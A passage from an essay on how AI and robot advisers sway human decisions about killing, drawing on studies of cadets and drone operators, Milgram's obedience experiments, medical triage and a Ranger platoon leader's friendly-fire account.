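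Most of the remaining gap is probably due to the task, in which people had only a fading memory to set against the robot's view. In the first experiment, volunteers who held firm had averaged 66% confidence in their answers, and those who gave way 49%. Volunteers in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong about that, but it is reasonable to defer to someone you believe is better when you are nearly guessing. The result is therefore more relevant to a supervisor whose only information comes from the system's own display than to an officer with a second sensor and an hour to spare.

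The experiments don't show what effect the killing had, because every volunteer had a missile to fire and nobody did the same memory task without one. But people were less likely to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies, which hints at some reluctance to kill, even in a game.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) compared morally difficult choices with others. Military cadets played drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to bystanders. They worked without an AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the difficult cases.

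The researchers also measured the cadets' *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions, in two ways. An indirect measure, which doesn't rely on self-reports, rose in the morally difficult cases. But the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI, so even advice to hold back seems to have had this effect.

In another study with cadets, the adviser was an assistant they had worked with for three months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked in a simulated command post, 21 with a human assistant and 41 with a robot. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians meant that 6 million soldiers would die, while saving all the soldiers meant that 4 million civilians would die.

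After the assistant advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer (10 of the 21 with a human assistant and 20 of the 41 with a robot). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two thirds of all the cadets ended with their first answer, and most of the others protected civilians more than they had at the start. One cadet wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness."

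The robot and the human swayed the cadets about equally, so this looks like ordinary susceptibility to advice and may have little to do with machines. Every cadet heard the two pieces of advice in the same order and no group went without advice, so the study can't separate the effect of the second piece from that of the cadets' original beliefs. It also can't show over-reliance, because nobody can say how accurate advice about 4 million civilians is.

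All these volunteers knew that nobody would die. Their behaviour shows that advice can sway people's decisions about killing, and roughly in which direction, but not how often it would sway someone who has to live with the result. Researchers could at least measure the effect of the *idea* of killing. In a task like Holbrook's, half of the volunteers would fire simulated missiles, and the other half would use the same symbols to decide where a drone should drop parcels. If the missile group deferred to the robot less often, the seriousness of the decision would have made them more careful.

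### Whether distance makes killing easier

Some people expect a supervisor to check more carefully when a life depends on it. Others expect screens and shared responsibility to make killing easier. The engineer Mary Cummings gave this second idea its usual name in a 2004 article on the design of weapon controls. She warned that an interface can become a *moral buffer* that lets people distance themselves from their actions and treat the computer as responsible.

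In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments on obedience in which he told volunteers to give another person what they were told were increasingly painful electric shocks. When that person was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the strongest shock. When volunteers had to force the person's hand onto a metal plate, 12 of 40 went that far. In a third version, the closest of these to a supervisor's position, the volunteer did a side task while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Critics have since argued that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, so these rates are doubtful for the same reason as the results from the drone games.

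Recent experiments with money show a milder version of the buffer. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided a sum between themselves and someone else, and those who used an AI gave away significantly less. The people who cared most about others were the most likely to use it. If that held for weapons, the officers with the strongest scruples would have the strongest motive to rely on the software. But these people could choose whether to use the AI, and splitting money selfishly is very different from killing someone.

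Responsibility can also shift from the machine to the human. *Who is controlling whom?*, an article on AI in security work, warns that a human who keeps the final decision may become a "moral scapegoat" for the machine's mistakes. An officer who expects to take the blame has a reason to check more carefully, or to refuse more targets than he should.

Drone crews offer the closest thing to evidence from real killing at a distance. If the buffer were complete, killing would trouble them little. In 2014, the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq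 or Afghanistan. After they adjusted for age, earlier illness and other differences, the two groups had similar rates of mental health problems.

So operators who were in no physical danger had about as much trouble as pilots who flew over the war. This doesn't show that the killing caused it, because drone crews also worked long shifts and went home to their families every day between missions. These studies also don't measure *moral injury*, the lasting harm that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. It is not a standard diagnosis, and a crew member may feel guilt without the fear that marks post-traumatic stress. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) surveyed 2,797 ground soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Those who had killed reported more post-traumatic symptoms, anger and alcohol abuse, even after the researchers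 adjusted for combat exposure.

Distress shows that killing from far away still weighs on people, but it is weak evidence of how well they decide. A crew can be distressed and still make bad decisions, and calm in a crew may come from either confidence or numbness.

Drone crews' experience may not apply to an officer with a target list either. A crew can watch a man for days, see him play with his children, and then keep the drone overhead after the strike to count the bodies. They see him much more closely than a bomber pilot would. An officer who approves 50 software recommendations in a day is just as far from the targets but doesn't watch them, and the watching is probably much of what troubles drone crews.

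Designers could restore some of the moral weight of killing. Nils Köbis, who studies how people delegate dishonest acts to AI, recommends interfaces that make it harder to hide behind the machine and easier to reflect on the consequences (*Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development). A weapon's screen could show who lives in the building before the officer can fire. It is unknown whether this would improve decisions or only upset the officers.

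### Doctors who decide about death

Clinicians also make decisions that end in death, so the claim that the civil jobs contain nothing comparable is too strong. A doctor who withdraws a ventilator knows that the patient will probably die within hours. But she acts for the patient's benefit, usually with the consent of the patient or the family, and she can take days to decide and ask colleagues. The patient, or someone who loves him, can also tell her that she has misunderstood, which nobody does for a man on a target list.

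In end-of-life care, many doctors find it harder to withdraw a treatment than not to start it, although most medical ethicists regard the two as morally equivalent. If weapon crews also find it harder to act than to let something happen, a crew on the loop may feel less responsible for an attack it allowed than an officer in the loop feels for one he authorised. The crew might then try less hard to stop a doubtful attack, though no study seems to have tested this on weapon crews.

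Triage is closer to war. After a disaster, one clinician may sort dozens of casualties in minutes, without asking for anyone's consent, and leave those with little chance of survival until last. Some of them die because of where she put them in the order, and she seldom learns whether a different order would have been better.

Only half of the officer's task resembles the triage clinician's. He has to judge whether the person he means to kill is a lawful target, and whether the expected harm to civilians nearby is excessive. In the second judgement he, like the clinician, foresees deaths that he doesn't want and weighs them against something else. Research on how she uses a score under pressure might therefore help with his estimate of civilian harm, but it can't help with the decision to kill somebody on purpose, which she never makes.

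Automation bias is also strong in medicine. *Diffused responsibility*, an article on clinical decision aids, describes a hypothetical clinician who fundamentally disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because it has always been right before. The patient is harmed, and the article discusses whether it is fair to hold only the clinician to account. The same question applies to an officer in that position, except that the person harmed never agreed to be in his care.

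### A platoon leader's mistake

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos told his commander at once that it had been his decision and his responsibility.

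Ramos concludes that machines should not make such decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. He argues that soldiers infer intent, weigh social cues and consider the context, while AI only computes probabilities.

His own story is an awkward example of this. Human judgement was fully in use that day, and it failed in much the same way as Haun's did at the barn in Viti, because all the signs pointed to the same wrong conclusion. More practice in moral judgement would probably not have helped, since Ramos knew whom he was allowed to shoot but was mistaken about who was there.

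In his account, judgement also means answering for the decision afterwards. He did that within minutes, and seventeen years later he still describes the mistake as his. The cadets who worked with an AI reported feeling less of this responsibility. His sense of responsibility didn't protect the two wounded men, but an officer who feels responsible for a mistake is more likely to report it, and armies find out about too few of their mistakes.

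Ramos says the outcome might have been different if software had combined his sensor data and flagged contradictions. Vallor likewise favours AI that gives soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on their own decisions, over AI that decides for them. *Who is controlling whom?* goes further and considers having the human act and the AI check. The officer would then keep practising the judgement that Vallor fears he will lose. The order of steps would matter, as it did in the experiments on advice under time pressure, so the software should show its objections only after the officer has decided, and early enough for him to change his decision.
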